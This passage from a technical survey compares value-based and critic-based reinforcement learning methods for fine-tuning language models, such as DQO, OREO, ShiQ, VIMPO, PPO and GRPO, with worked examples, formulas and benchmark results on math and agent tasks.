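The drop may have another cause. In a finite answer, the weight left over after the last step usually goes to the full return. The formula in Ji and colleagues' paper omits this, so for $\lambda$ below 1 the weights add up to less than 1, and to much less near the end of an answer. If their code does the same, the targets near the end are too small, and the comparison exaggerates the harm from relying on the critic.

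Full returns ($\lambda = 1$) are less precise in the two-step example. On the first update for "bad, then success", the gap for the bad step is 1 − 0.677 = +0.323, just as in the whole-response loss. Training makes the bad step more likely because this answer happened to recover. The push becomes negative only when averaged over many answers, since nine out of ten continuations from the bad step fail. The critic still distinguishes between positions, because each gap uses the value at its own starting point, but it no longer removes the effect of luck in later steps.

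### Importance weighting

The value of a state is an average over what the current policy would do next, but the logged answers come from the reference policy. Suppose training has raised the chance of the good first step to 0.9 in the two-step example and left the second step unchanged. The true soft value of this policy at the start is 0.546, but fitting the value to the logged data, where half the answers still begin with the bad step, gives 0.705. The estimate is too high because the drift term adds to the value whenever an answer begins with the bad step, which the policy now takes less often than the reference, and the data contain many such answers.

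Importance weighting corrects the mix by multiplying each answer's loss by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Here the ratios are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for answers that start well and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the others, which brings the weighted average back to 0.546.

For long answers, the ratio is a product of hundreds of token ratios and can become enormous, so DQO caps it at $e$ (about 2.72). A 500-token answer reaches this cap if each token has become 0.2% more likely on average. DQO sets no lower limit, so an answer that has become much less likely under the policy has almost no effect on further training.

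In Ji and colleagues' tests on Gemma, removing the weights from the policy loss lowered accuracy by at least 3.8 points on GSM8K and 2.2 on MATH. Removing them only from the value loss barely changed GSM8K scores but lowered MATH scores by 2.6 points when decoding used the most likely tokens and 1.7 when it used sampling. The larger effect in the policy loss is a little surprising, since the usual argument for weighting concerns the values. One possible explanation is that the weights stop training from lowering the probability of failed answers that are already unlikely.

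Clavier and colleagues avoid importance weights, arguing that they make training noisy. The weights are unnecessary at the optimum. In the table of four answers, the reward minus the summed log-ratio is 0.677 for every answer, so any mix of answers gives the same starting value. The weights matter while the networks are still approaching the optimum, or if they never reach it.

### Earlier and later methods

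DQO and OREO belong to a family of methods that differ mainly in where they store the value and how much text they check at once. Nachum and colleagues established the approach in 2017 with path consistency learning. In 2023, Snell and colleagues published ILQL (Implicit Language Q-Learning), which applied learned values to text generation. ShiQ, from Clavier and colleagues, needs no separate critic. *VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for online training that doesn't need one either.

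| Method | Where it keeps the value | Stretch that each error covers | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path consistency learning | A separate network, or one shared with the policy | Any fixed number of steps | New samples and stored old ones |
| ILQL | Separate networks, also needed to generate text | One step | Fixed dataset |
| DRO | A separate network that rates prompts | Whole answer | Fixed dataset |
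| DQO | A separate network | A mix set by λ | Fixed dataset |
| OREO | A separate network | From each position to the end | Fixed dataset, optionally renewed between rounds |
| ShiQ | The policy's own raw scores | From each position to the end | Fixed dataset or new samples |
| VIMPO | Implied by the policy's log-ratios | Whole answer | New samples in groups |

**Path consistency learning** sums the soft Bellman equation over several steps, so the intermediate values cancel, and penalizes the squared gap between the two sides. The equation holds on any path because its log-probability term accounts for how unlikely the best policy would be to take the recorded action. Ordinary Q-learning can't safely sum over several steps of old data, because its values are based on taking the best action at every later step, and a recorded action may have been a poor one.

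Nachum and colleagues used an entropy bonus, which favors varied behavior. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the follow-up method Trust-PCL replaced this bonus with relative entropy (KL divergence). This made its objective similar to the one now used for language models.

Nachum and colleagues note that the squared gap is a biased measure when the environment is random, as it can be for agents. In the ticket-search example, whether the website works is a matter of chance, but the loss counts that randomness as error. Training can then reduce the loss by moving the values of the two outcomes closer together, which makes both wrong.

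ILQL leaves the original language model unchanged. According to Ji and colleagues, it trains networks for $Q$ and $V$ and uses them during generation to shift the model's token probabilities toward higher expected reward. DQO and OREO store the same kind of information in the policy's weights, so the finished model can run without a critic. OREO's critic can still be used, however. Wang and colleagues use it to keep the most promising partial solutions during a search in math, and to choose among several sampled actions for a household-task agent.

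**ShiQ** stores the value of a state in the model's logits, the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities. This works because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the two-step example, the logit of the good first step rises by 1.81 and that of the bad one by 0.49. The difference between the two rises gives the good step its probability of 0.79, and the overall rise gives the starting value of 0.677.

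Clavier and colleagues measure both the logits and the stored value relative to the reference model. Otherwise, the loss would change the model even if every reward were zero. They also use targets that run to the end of the answer, for the reason given above.

ShiQ was the only method that consistently collected both rewards on a 5×5 grid, where an agent could earn 4 on the way and 3 at the goal. The two whole-response methods, DPO and contrastive policy gradient, relied on rewards at the end of each path, so the test partly compares methods with different information. On single-turn chat data, ShiQ did about as well as contrastive policy gradient. It did better on a multi-turn test of calling software functions, where it could use the position of each turn's reward.

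**VIMPO** changes the definition of value. It uses the plain expected reward and leaves future drift penalties out, which adds a correction to the equation. With $\rho^*_t$ for $\beta$ times the best policy's log-ratio, the drop in value becomes

$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1}) = r(s_t,a_t) - \rho^*_t + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t$$

$\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the policy's average log-ratio over all possible next tokens at that point. This leads to a slightly different policy. In the two-step example, the chance of the good first step becomes 0.74 instead of 0.79, because the second step's drift penalties no longer affect the choice of the first step.

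VIMPO has two losses. The first compares the sum of an answer's corrected log-ratios with the answer's reward minus the average reward of answers to the same prompt. The second uses each token's corrected log-ratio as its advantage in a PPO-style update. The reward therefore constrains only the sum, and the policy determines how that sum is divided among tokens. A token that has already become more likely than expected gets a positive advantage, so a wrong division could reinforce itself.

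Kang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0005. If half the answers to a prompt are correct, a correct one would need corrected log-ratios totaling 1,000 to bring the first loss to zero. Training is unlikely to get close to that, so this loss mostly makes whole answers more or less likely. It improved the model when used alone, but learning was much faster with the token-level update. On four math benchmarks, the full method averaged 39.5% and GRPO averaged 37.4%, with one training run each on a 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers did not compare the method with a well-tuned critic.

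Training a separate critic before the policy can also make the critic more reliable. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, point out that when a policy and critic train together, each one's target shifts as the other changes. They fit a critic to success rates from sampled continuations, then freeze it. The policy trains on the resulting step advantages, with a squared loss that moves each step's log-ratio toward its advantage divided by $\beta$.

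These targets can't all be met exactly. In the two-step example, the plain success rates are 0.45 at the start, 0.8 after the good step and 0.1 after the bad one, which gives advantages of +0.35 and −0.35. The targets would put the probabilities of the two first steps at 1.01 and 0.25, which add up to more than 1, so the policy can only approximate them. Liu and colleagues prove that the trained policy still improves on the reference under certain conditions, unless the reference is already optimal.

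## Do value-based methods beat DPO on the same data?

DQO and OREO usually beat DPO in their developers' tests when all the methods learned from the same pool of answers. But in about half of those tests, DPO also lost to a much simpler method that imitates the correct answers and discards the wrong ones.

### The developers' comparisons

Ji and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each training problem and checked the final results. DQO and DRO trained on all 20 answers with their scores, DPO on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, and the imitation method on only the correct answers. Two of the three models, Gemma and Qwen2, trained on GSM8K and MATH. The third, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model, was first trained to write long solutions using 4,096 examples from a larger model, and then trained on about 8,900 olympiad-level problems.

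Wang and colleagues sampled 10 answers per problem for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they sampled 16 and kept at most eight. They also trained an agent on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, using data from five attempts at each task. The agent issues commands such as "go to desk 1" and has 40 steps to finish.

| Model and test | Before | Correct answers only | DPO | DRO | DQO or OREO |
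|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, Qwen with long solutions, AIME 2024 | 14.33 | 23.11 | 17.44 | 17.00 | 25.33 |
| Same model, MATH | 58.56 | 71.40 | 68.16 | 66.92 | 74.22 |
| Ji and colleagues, Gemma 7B, MATH | 17.04 | 21.74 | 23.18 | 24.56 | 24.90 |
| Ji and colleagues, Qwen2-7B, MATH | 53.74 | 57.50 | 58.68 | 58.50 | 59.14 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 47.5 | 50.3 | 49.2 | – | 52.5 |
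| Wang and colleagues, DeepSeekMath-7B, MATH | 46.8 | 47.2 | 47.2 | – | 49.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, MiniCPM-2B, ALFWorld, unseen settings | 67.2 | 68.7 | 69.4 | – | 79.1 |
| Same model, ALFWorld, seen settings | 62.9 | 79.3 | 64.3 | – | 80.7 |

On MATH, the value-based method beats DPO by 0.5 to 6.1 points, but it beats the best simpler method in each comparison by only 0.3 to 2.8. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, DQO's lead over imitation averages less than one problem. The largest gain over every alternative is in unseen ALFWorld settings, where OREO completed 106 of 134 tasks and DPO completed 93. In settings seen in training, OREO completed 113 of 140 tasks and imitation completed 111.

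### How much of the gain comes from separate steps

DRO is a better comparison for DQO than DPO is. DRO trains on the same scored answers, also learns a value function, and was tuned over the same range of settings, but it treats each answer as one action. On MATH, DQO led DRO by only 0.34 points on Gemma and 0.64 on Qwen2. On the model with long solutions, DQO led by 7.3 points.

That pattern fits the idea that flat credit works worse on longer answers. But imitation also gives every token of a correct answer the same weight, and it beat DRO by 4.5 points on the same model. One possible reason is that this model was still learning to write long solutions. Some of its samples hit the 4,096-token limit, and imitating correct answers teaches a model to finish within that limit.

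The OREO ablation is a cleaner test of action size, because all three versions use the same answers and rewards. The response-level version did worse on both GSM8K and MATH, while the step-level version roughly matched the token-level one and was slightly better on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suggest that errors in the critic's value at each token add noise, which would explain why token-level actions did no better than step-level ones.

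Even this comparison depends on tuning. The loss has a different scale in each version, so the researchers tried drift penalty strengths of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3 for the step and response versions. The response version did best at 0.3, the highest value tried, so a stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

Adding process scores to DQO improved accuracy by only 0.53 points on GSM8K and 0.32 on MATH with greedy decoding (always picking the most likely next token), or about 7 of 1,319 problems and 16 of 5,000. The process scores relied on the same final-answer check that already trained the critic, so they contained no independent judgment of the reasoning. Human step labels could add one, so this result is weak evidence about their value.

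### Pairs, missing pairs and tuning

Only about 19% of Gemma's answers to the MATH training problems were correct, so wrong answers often had few or no correct ones to pair with. DQO can still train on those wrong answers.

However, it isn't clear how much DQO gains from problems where every answer is wrong. When all answers earn the same reward, the reward gives almost no signal for changing the policy, so these answers are mainly useful for training the critic to recognize failing solutions. DPO also had plenty of text to learn from. For the long-solution model, it trained on 121,332 pairs, or 242,664 answers counting repeats, while DQO used 178,380 answers.

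Training on single answers doesn't guarantee an advantage either. Ji and colleagues trained KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from answers labeled good or bad, on the same full pool as DQO. It did worse than DPO on two of their three models, although they used DPO's settings for it instead of tuning it separately.

DPO can also fail on preference pairs when a task has only one decision. Clavier and colleagues tested it on a problem with three possible actions, worth 2.5, 2 and 1, using simulated preferences that always favored the action with the higher reward. DPO converged to the wrong policy, while two methods that used the numerical rewards found the right one. With only one decision, there was no credit to divide among steps. DPO failed because its derivation assumes that the better action sometimes loses the comparison. Labels from a final-answer checker also violate this assumption,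 because a correct answer always beats an incorrect one.

The developers also tuned their own methods more thoroughly, at least in the DQO study. Ji and colleagues chose DPO's settings from six combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate and trained it for one epoch (one pass over the data). For DQO, they had 30 possible combinations, trained for up to five epochs, and kept the best checkpoint. Wang and colleagues report one DPO setting for all their experiments. On ALFWorld, they trained OREO for three epochs and DPO for one.

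Ji and colleagues had not released their code for DQO, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own version and trained it on the data they used for OREO. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their DQO scored 49.4 on MATH, about the same as DPO (49.2) but below imitation (50.3) and OREO (52.5). DQO and OREO are closely related, so either OREO's modifications are important or each method performs best when its inventors implement it.

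All these models had 7 billion parameters or fewer. Liu and colleagues tested their method with a separately trained critic on models of up to 72 billion parameters and report gains of 1 to 8 points on MATH. But they compared each model with itself before training, so their results don't show whether DPO would have done as well.

### Later results are less favorable

Researchers with no stake in OREO found a smaller benefit. Choi and colleagues tested it against online versions of DPO and DRO while developing a rival method of their own. The table shows the average of their single-attempt scores on five math benchmarks:

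| Starting model | Before | Online DPO | DRO | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.4 | 30.8 | 31.4 | 30.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.4 | 13.2 | 12.9 | 14.4 |

None of the three methods clearly wins, and on Llama, OREO did no better than the untrained model. Three of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little. Unlike in the offline tests, each method trained on fresh samples, with two answers per problem for DPO and one for OREO. Choi and colleagues attribute OREO's weak results to the difficulty of training an accurate critic, as they did in their text-generation tests.

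Another offline comparison, *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025), suggests that DPO's weakness in math can be reduced without a critic. It attributes much of the problem to gradient entanglement. Correct and incorrect solutions share many symbols and intermediate steps, so lowering the probability of an incorrect solution can also lower the probability of similar text in correct ones. On MATH, the updates from correct and incorrect answers opposed each other much more strongly than on movie reviews or chat data, and the incorrect answers produced larger gradients.

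Their method, Future Policy Approximation (FPA), reduces the push against an incorrect answer before its probability has fallen too far. It starts from a simple offline method that raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of incorrect ones. The weight of each answer is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so an unlikely incorrect answer has less influence. FPA computes this weight from a forecast of where training is heading. With $h_\theta$ for the policy's logits and $h_{\text{ref}}$ for those of the reference, the forecast is

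$$\hat h = h_\theta + \lambda\,(h_\theta - h_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose the model has two possible next tokens, and the probability of one has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6 during training. With $\lambda = 2$, the forecast probability is 0.17. If that token belongs to an incorrect answer, FPA treats the answer as much less likely than it currently is, so it pushes its probability down less.

FPA still gives every token in an answer the same weight. Oh and colleagues sampled eight answers per MATH training problem and averaged the results over seven math benchmarks:

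| Model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Same method without forecast | FPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.75 | 40.79 | 47.85 | 46.26 | 51.77 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.56 | 45.73 | 45.58 | 47.38 | 49.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.63 | 28.96 | 29.66 | 29.67 | 30.86 |

DPO beat supervised fine-tuning by 7 points on the first model. FPA beat DPO by about 4 points on that model, 4 on the second and 1 on the third, without using a critic or assigning separate credit to steps. The researchers were again testing their own method, but they tuned every baseline, and FPA beat the best version of each. They didn't include DQO or OREO, so we can't tell from this experiment whether adding a critic would improve FPA.

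When trained on the 10,000 step pairs from Step-DPO, Qwen3-4B-Base still averaged lower with DPO (44.22) than with FPA (47.27). Both methods scored higher when trained on whole answers. Oh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because other models wrote the step pairs, while Qwen3 wrote the whole answers itself.

The case for a value function is strongest when feedback arrives at several points. In a function-calling test, ShiQ used the position of each turn's reward and outperformed a version of DPO adapted to several turns.

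### Refreshing the data can close the gap

DPO's results on reasoning also depend on how old its preference pairs are. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with reference answers. They paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one and varied only how often they updated the copy of the model used to generate answers to match the current policy.

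| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 |
| DPO, new copy every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 |
| DPO, new copy every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 |

Refreshing the copy every 100 updates raised the Math500 score by 5.2 points, with standard errors of 1.6 for offline DPO and 1.2 for the refreshed version. Refreshing more often did not clearly raise it further. Fully online DPO and GRPO reached similar scores. The loss always treated each answer as one action, so the improvement came entirely from newer data.

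Refreshing DPO's pairs with new answers means the methods no longer train on the same data, but the option matters to anyone with a fixed budget. Sampling new answers takes compute, and so does training a critic. On eight A100 GPUs, Ji and colleagues needed about 8 hours to train Gemma or Qwen2 with DQO, 4 hours with DPO and 1 hour by imitation. If the current model can write new answers and a program can check them, refreshing DPO's pairs is a sensible first experiment. It isn't possible with a fixed log of agent runs and no way to collect more.

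When Wang and colleagues ran three rounds of sampling new data and training on it, OREO kept improving, while imitation showed signs of leveling off by the third round. They suggest that each new policy fails in new ways and that OREO can learn from those failures.

### Using the critic after training

A critic can still be useful after training, which makes the extra work of training one easier to justify. Wang and colleagues used OREO's critic to guide a beam search, which develops several partial solutions at once. With a beam of seven, the model generates seven possible next steps for each of seven partial solutions. The critic scores the 49 results, and the search keeps the seven with the highest scores.

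This raised accuracy over greedy decoding by a relative 11.4% on GSM8K and 17.9% on a 500-problem subset of MATH. A 17.9% increase on OREO's full MATH score of 52.5 would be about 9 points, nearly three times its lead over DPO from training alone.

The search also generates roughly 49 times as many steps as greedy decoding. With that much compute, a developer could sample dozens of complete solutions from a DPO-trained model and take the most common answer, which would be a fairer comparison than a single greedy attempt. A developer could also train a separate critic to guide the DPO model, though OREO has the advantage of already producing one during training.

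An agent often can't try several sequences of actions and then return to the best one. For ALFWorld, the model instead proposed several actions at each step, and the agent took the one the critic scored highest. Choosing among five proposals raised the success rate significantly, and using more than five helped little.

Both uses depend on the critic's ratings of unfinished work, which can be erratic. In one example from Ji and colleagues, a solution to a problem about baseball cards wrongly set two people's card counts equal. DQO's critic lowered the solution's value from 0.67 to 0.10 at the mistake and then almost to zero. Two segments after the mistake, the value rose to 0.47, although the model had only derived a contradiction from its error. A search that compared partial solutions at that point could have kept this one.

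## Sampling during training: a critic or a group comparison

When a program can score new answers during training, the practical alternative to a value-based method is usually GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), not DPO. GRPO uses the rewards directly instead of turning them into pairs and, like DPO, needs no critic. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 showed strong reasoning with GRPO. Newer critic-based methods have since reportedly outperformed GRPO, so whether to use a critic is again an open question.

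PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and GRPO both compare an answer's reward with a baseline, an estimate of the reward the model would usually get. PPO's baseline comes from the critic, and GRPO's is the average reward of several answers to the same prompt.

### Two ways to compute an advantage

In each round of PPO, the policy generates answers, a checker or reward model scores them, and the critic estimates a value at every token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the reward model stays fixed during training, whereas the critic has to keep learning because it predicts how well the current policy will do.

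Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) turns the critic's values into credit. It starts from the one-step change in value and adds later changes with shrinking weights:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 0$, a token's credit is just the immediate change. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel and leave the final reward minus the value before the token, $R - V_\phi(s_t)$. With $\rho_t$ for the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, PPO then maximizes the average of

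$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives every token of answer $i$ the same advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. If six of eight answers to the pens problem are correct, these are 0.75 and 0.43, so each token of a correct answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each token of an incorrect one gets −1.73. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero. A common variant, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by $\sigma_R$, so with six correct answers the advantages are +0.25 and −0.75.

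The table applies both methods to the failed solution, using the invented values from earlier and treating each piece of text as one action:

| Text written | PPO, λ = 0 | PPO, λ = 0.5 | PPO, λ = 1 | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 12 =" | 0 | −0.37 | −0.77 | −0.75 |
| "38" | −0.72 | −0.73 | −0.77 | −0.75 |
| "38 − 8 =" | 0 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.75 |
| "30", end | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.75 |

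Even with a perfect critic, PPO at $\lambda = 1$ penalizes the harmless opening as much as the mistake, but does not penalize the correct subtraction. A lower $\lambda$ spares the opening too, but only if the critic rates the next state correctly. At $\lambda = 1$, critic errors make the update noisier without changing its average direction. At lower values, they can also push the average in the wrong direction.

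The critic is often a second network as large as the policy. It essentially doubles the memory needed for training, according to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026). GRPO saves that memory but has to sample several answers to every prompt.

### PPO leads with small batches, and GRPO catches up

Most comparisons of the two methods use a single batch size, the number of complete answers or agent runs behind each policy update. Wei and colleagues varied it across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They used three kinds of task:

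- two control problems, swinging up a pendulum and moving a simulated runner called HalfCheetah
- math problems with answers of up to 4,096 tokens
- terminal agents that run commands for up to 64 turns, with hidden tests scoring the final state

Every task gave one reward at the end. PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective and the same number of trajectories (answers or runs) per update. GRPO usually sampled 16 trajectories per prompt, while PPO sampled one for each of many more prompts.

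The researchers also varied how heavily PPO relied on its critic. They set $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$, where $H$ is the length of the trajectory, so that longer trajectories get a $\lambda$ closer to 1. In a long trajectory, the first token's credit then includes the final reward with a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$. This is 0.00005 for $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.14 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.51 for $\alpha = 1.5$. The language-model results are average test scores:

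| Task | Trajectories per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Math | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Math | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal agents | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal agents | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal agents | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO led by up to 5.9 points with smaller batches of terminal runs, but with 2,048 runs per batch, all three methods were within 0.6 points of each other. In math, GRPO overtook the PPO version that relied most on its critic and caught up with the other two. In the control tasks, GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons at the largest batch size.

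GRPO needed larger batches to overtake PPO when episodes were longer. On the pendulum, GRPO led the PPO variant that relied most on its critic from a batch of 4 with 5-step episodes, from 256 with 25-step episodes, and only at 65,536 with 200-step episodes.

Using a critic was more efficient when compute was limited. With 128 terminal runs per update, PPO at $\alpha = 0.5$ reached 33.8 using an estimated 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO needed 512 runs per update and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9. At 2,048 runs per update, however, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18–29% less compute.

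These estimates leave out pretraining the critic, which took about 50 GPU-hours for the terminal task and was shared by all the PPO runs. Adding all of it to the small PPO run would bring that run's total to only 141 GPU-hours. The exact crossover for terminal agents is uncertain because each setting had just one training run, but the math experiments had three runs per setting and show the same pattern.

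### Alignment and noise

Wei and colleagues explain the crossover by the direction of each method's gradient estimate. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between a method's average estimate and the true gradient, so a perfect average has an alignment of 1. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the estimate from a single trajectory, divided by the squared length of the average estimate. For a batch of $B$ trajectories, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is approximately

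$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

A larger batch averages out the noise, but it can't raise the cosine above $c$. Relying on an imperfect critic typically lowers both the noise and the alignment, which helps with small batches and hurts with large ones. Let $k = (c_{\text{GRPO}}/c_{\text{PPO}})^2$. If PPO has the lower alignment but leads at small batches, the two methods are equal at

$$B^* = \frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - k\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{k - 1}$$

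Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 200, while GRPO has an alignment of 0.95 and a noise scale of 1,000. Then $k$ is 1.41, and the crossover is (1,000 − 282) / 0.41, or about 1,750 trajectories. At a batch size of 128, the expected cosine is 0.50 for PPO and 0.32 for GRPO. At 16,384, it is 0.80 for PPO and 0.92 for GRPO.

If PPO relied less on its critic, its alignment might be 0.93 and its noise scale 400, which would move the crossover to about 13,400. This fits the results for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1.5, where GRPO matched PPO in the language-model tasks but did not beat it.

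The researchers tested this account on the control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million trajectories. The formula closely predicted the measured cosines. On HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was always lower than GRPO's, but its noise was also lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5-step episodes to 4,032 with 200-step episodes, which helps explain why longer tasks favor a critic.

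They didn't make these measurements during the language-model training runs they compared. The formula also describes only one update, while PPO and GRPO may follow different paths over hundreds of updates. For most developers, running a short trial of both methods at the planned batch size is probably easier than estimating the four quantities.

### How critics fail on long answers

**A critic's value estimates can start out wrong** because developers often initialize the critic from a reward model. *VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, points out that a reward model is trained to score only finished answers and tends to give unfinished text lower scores. The estimated value then rises as the answer gets longer, so early in training almost every token seems to improve the answer.

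With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.95, a common choice, the final reward can't correct this, because its weight 100 tokens before the end is only $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$.

*VAPO* first trains the critic on answers from a frozen policy. It then uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's training targets and the length-dependent $\lambda$ described above for the policy. Training Qwen2.5-32B this way gave a score of 60.4 on AIME 2024, compared with about 5 for ordinary PPO and about 50 for DAPO, a refined form of GRPO. *VAPO* also takes group sampling from GRPO and adds an imitation loss on correct answers, so the improvement can't be attributed to the critic alone.

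Very small changes to $\lambda$ can matter at these lengths. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) compared $\lambda = 1$ with 0.999888 on reasoning tasks of up to 8,192 tokens. The lower value, which gives the final reward about 40% of its full weight at the first token, significantly improved training rewards. Tests that compare only 0.95 with 1, including the DQO experiment, can't detect such a benefit.

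**Its values can be too flat.** Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, checked critics against success rates from repeated continuations. The success rates often jumped or dropped sharply between steps, while the critic's values barely moved. The researchers trace part of the problem to the training target, which is the same final reward $R$ at every position. With $v_t$ for the predictions and $\bar v$ for their average, the loss on one answer is

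$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The last term penalizes any variation within the answer. For the failed pens solution, the correct values of 0.77, 0.77, 0.05 and 0.05 give a loss of 0.30, while predicting their average of 0.41 everywhere gives 0.17. But averaged over enough different answers, the correct values still have the lowest loss, so the penalty matters mainly when data are limited or the critic can't fit the values well.

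Li and colleagues' other explanation is that neighboring positions share almost all their text and produce nearly identical updates. Their method, SP³O, trains the critic at only three well-separated positions per answer. This reduced the critic's error by 36% at a point 30% of the way through an answer, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%, and improved the trained policy.

**The critic can get the direction of a change wrong.** *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a solution in which the model correctly wrote that $\sin^2 x = 0$ and then falsely concluded that $x = 0$ was the only solution. The success rate estimated from continuations fell by 0.992, but the critic's value rose by 0.036. Across many answers, the critic predicted the direction of change no better than chance. It was right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end.

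PPO can still learn with such a critic, because the final reward also enters the advantage. But the critic doesn't provide the detailed credit that was the reason for training it.

TPPO (Tracking-Value PPO) has the critic predict changes instead of separate values. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} = \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

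In the pens problem, "38" appears after "3 × 12 =" in 1.3% of successful answers and 82.6% of failed ones. The log of that ratio is −4.15, which is the change in log-odds when the value falls from 0.77 to 0.05. TPPO's critic outputs one such log ratio per token, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability. It learns from final results, without step labels or extra samples.

Wang and colleagues report that TPPO outperforms PPO on math by an average of 7.0 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 8.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The critic's measured improvement is much smaller. In a test with a fixed policy, the share of directions it predicted correctly rose from 50.7% to 52.7%, or from 51.1% to 53.9% after excluding the noisiest comparisons. Either small improvements add up over thousands of tokens, or TPPO helps in some way that this test doesn't measure.

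The same formula can also replace the critic. *OPPO* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) compares the probability a language model assigns to each token with and without the correct answer in its prompt. Adding up the log-ratios of these probabilities gives a running estimate of the chance of success. This takes one extra pass over each sampled answer and no extra sampling, but requires a known correct answer.

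### Extra information and steadier training

A critic can judge a partial answer more easily if it is given the correct one. For example, judging a half-filled Sudoku requires solving much of the puzzle unless the critic receives the completed grid. Venkatraman and colleagues gave critics such information but hid it from the policy. The extra information doesn't bias the update at $\lambda = 1$, as long as it doesn't depend on the token whose credit is being computed. A reference solution meets this condition, but the rest of the model's own answer or its test results would not.

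The critic with extra information did best in all four experiments, which used a 4-billion-parameter model, and gained most on Sudoku. In a task about predicting program inputs and outputs, an ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average, but the critic that also received the other three answers in the group and their rewards did better than the average.

The same researchers also combined the two baselines. Their method, TETHER, uses

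$$b_t = (1-\rho)\,b_{\text{group}} + \rho\,V_\phi(s_t)$$

where $b_{\text{group}}$ is the average reward of the other answers in the group. Training starts at $\rho = 0$, and earlier batches determine how far to shift toward the critic. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, though on Sudoku it remained behind the group average. It is a fairly safe way to add a critic to an existing GRPO system, at the price of paying for both.

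A more accurate critic doesn't always produce a better policy. Wei and colleagues found that a critic given the reference solution explained 97% of the variation in rewards at the last token of math answers, compared with 53% for a critic without it. But the validation scores of the policies trained with these critics differed by at most 0.9 points.

Similarly, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found that giving the critic the grading rubric on open-ended tasks made it more accurate but did not improve the policy. On a small math dataset, giving the critic the hidden answers sped up learning but caused earlier overfitting.

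Their main contribution is a training recipe, which they developed on 1,460 math problems that the starting model could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly full reward on such a set, but ordinary PPO collapsed. They changed one part at a time:

1. **Limit the change in a token's probability instead of its ratio.** With a 20% ratio limit, PPO would clip a token rising from 1% to 2% but allow one to rise from 80% to 95%.
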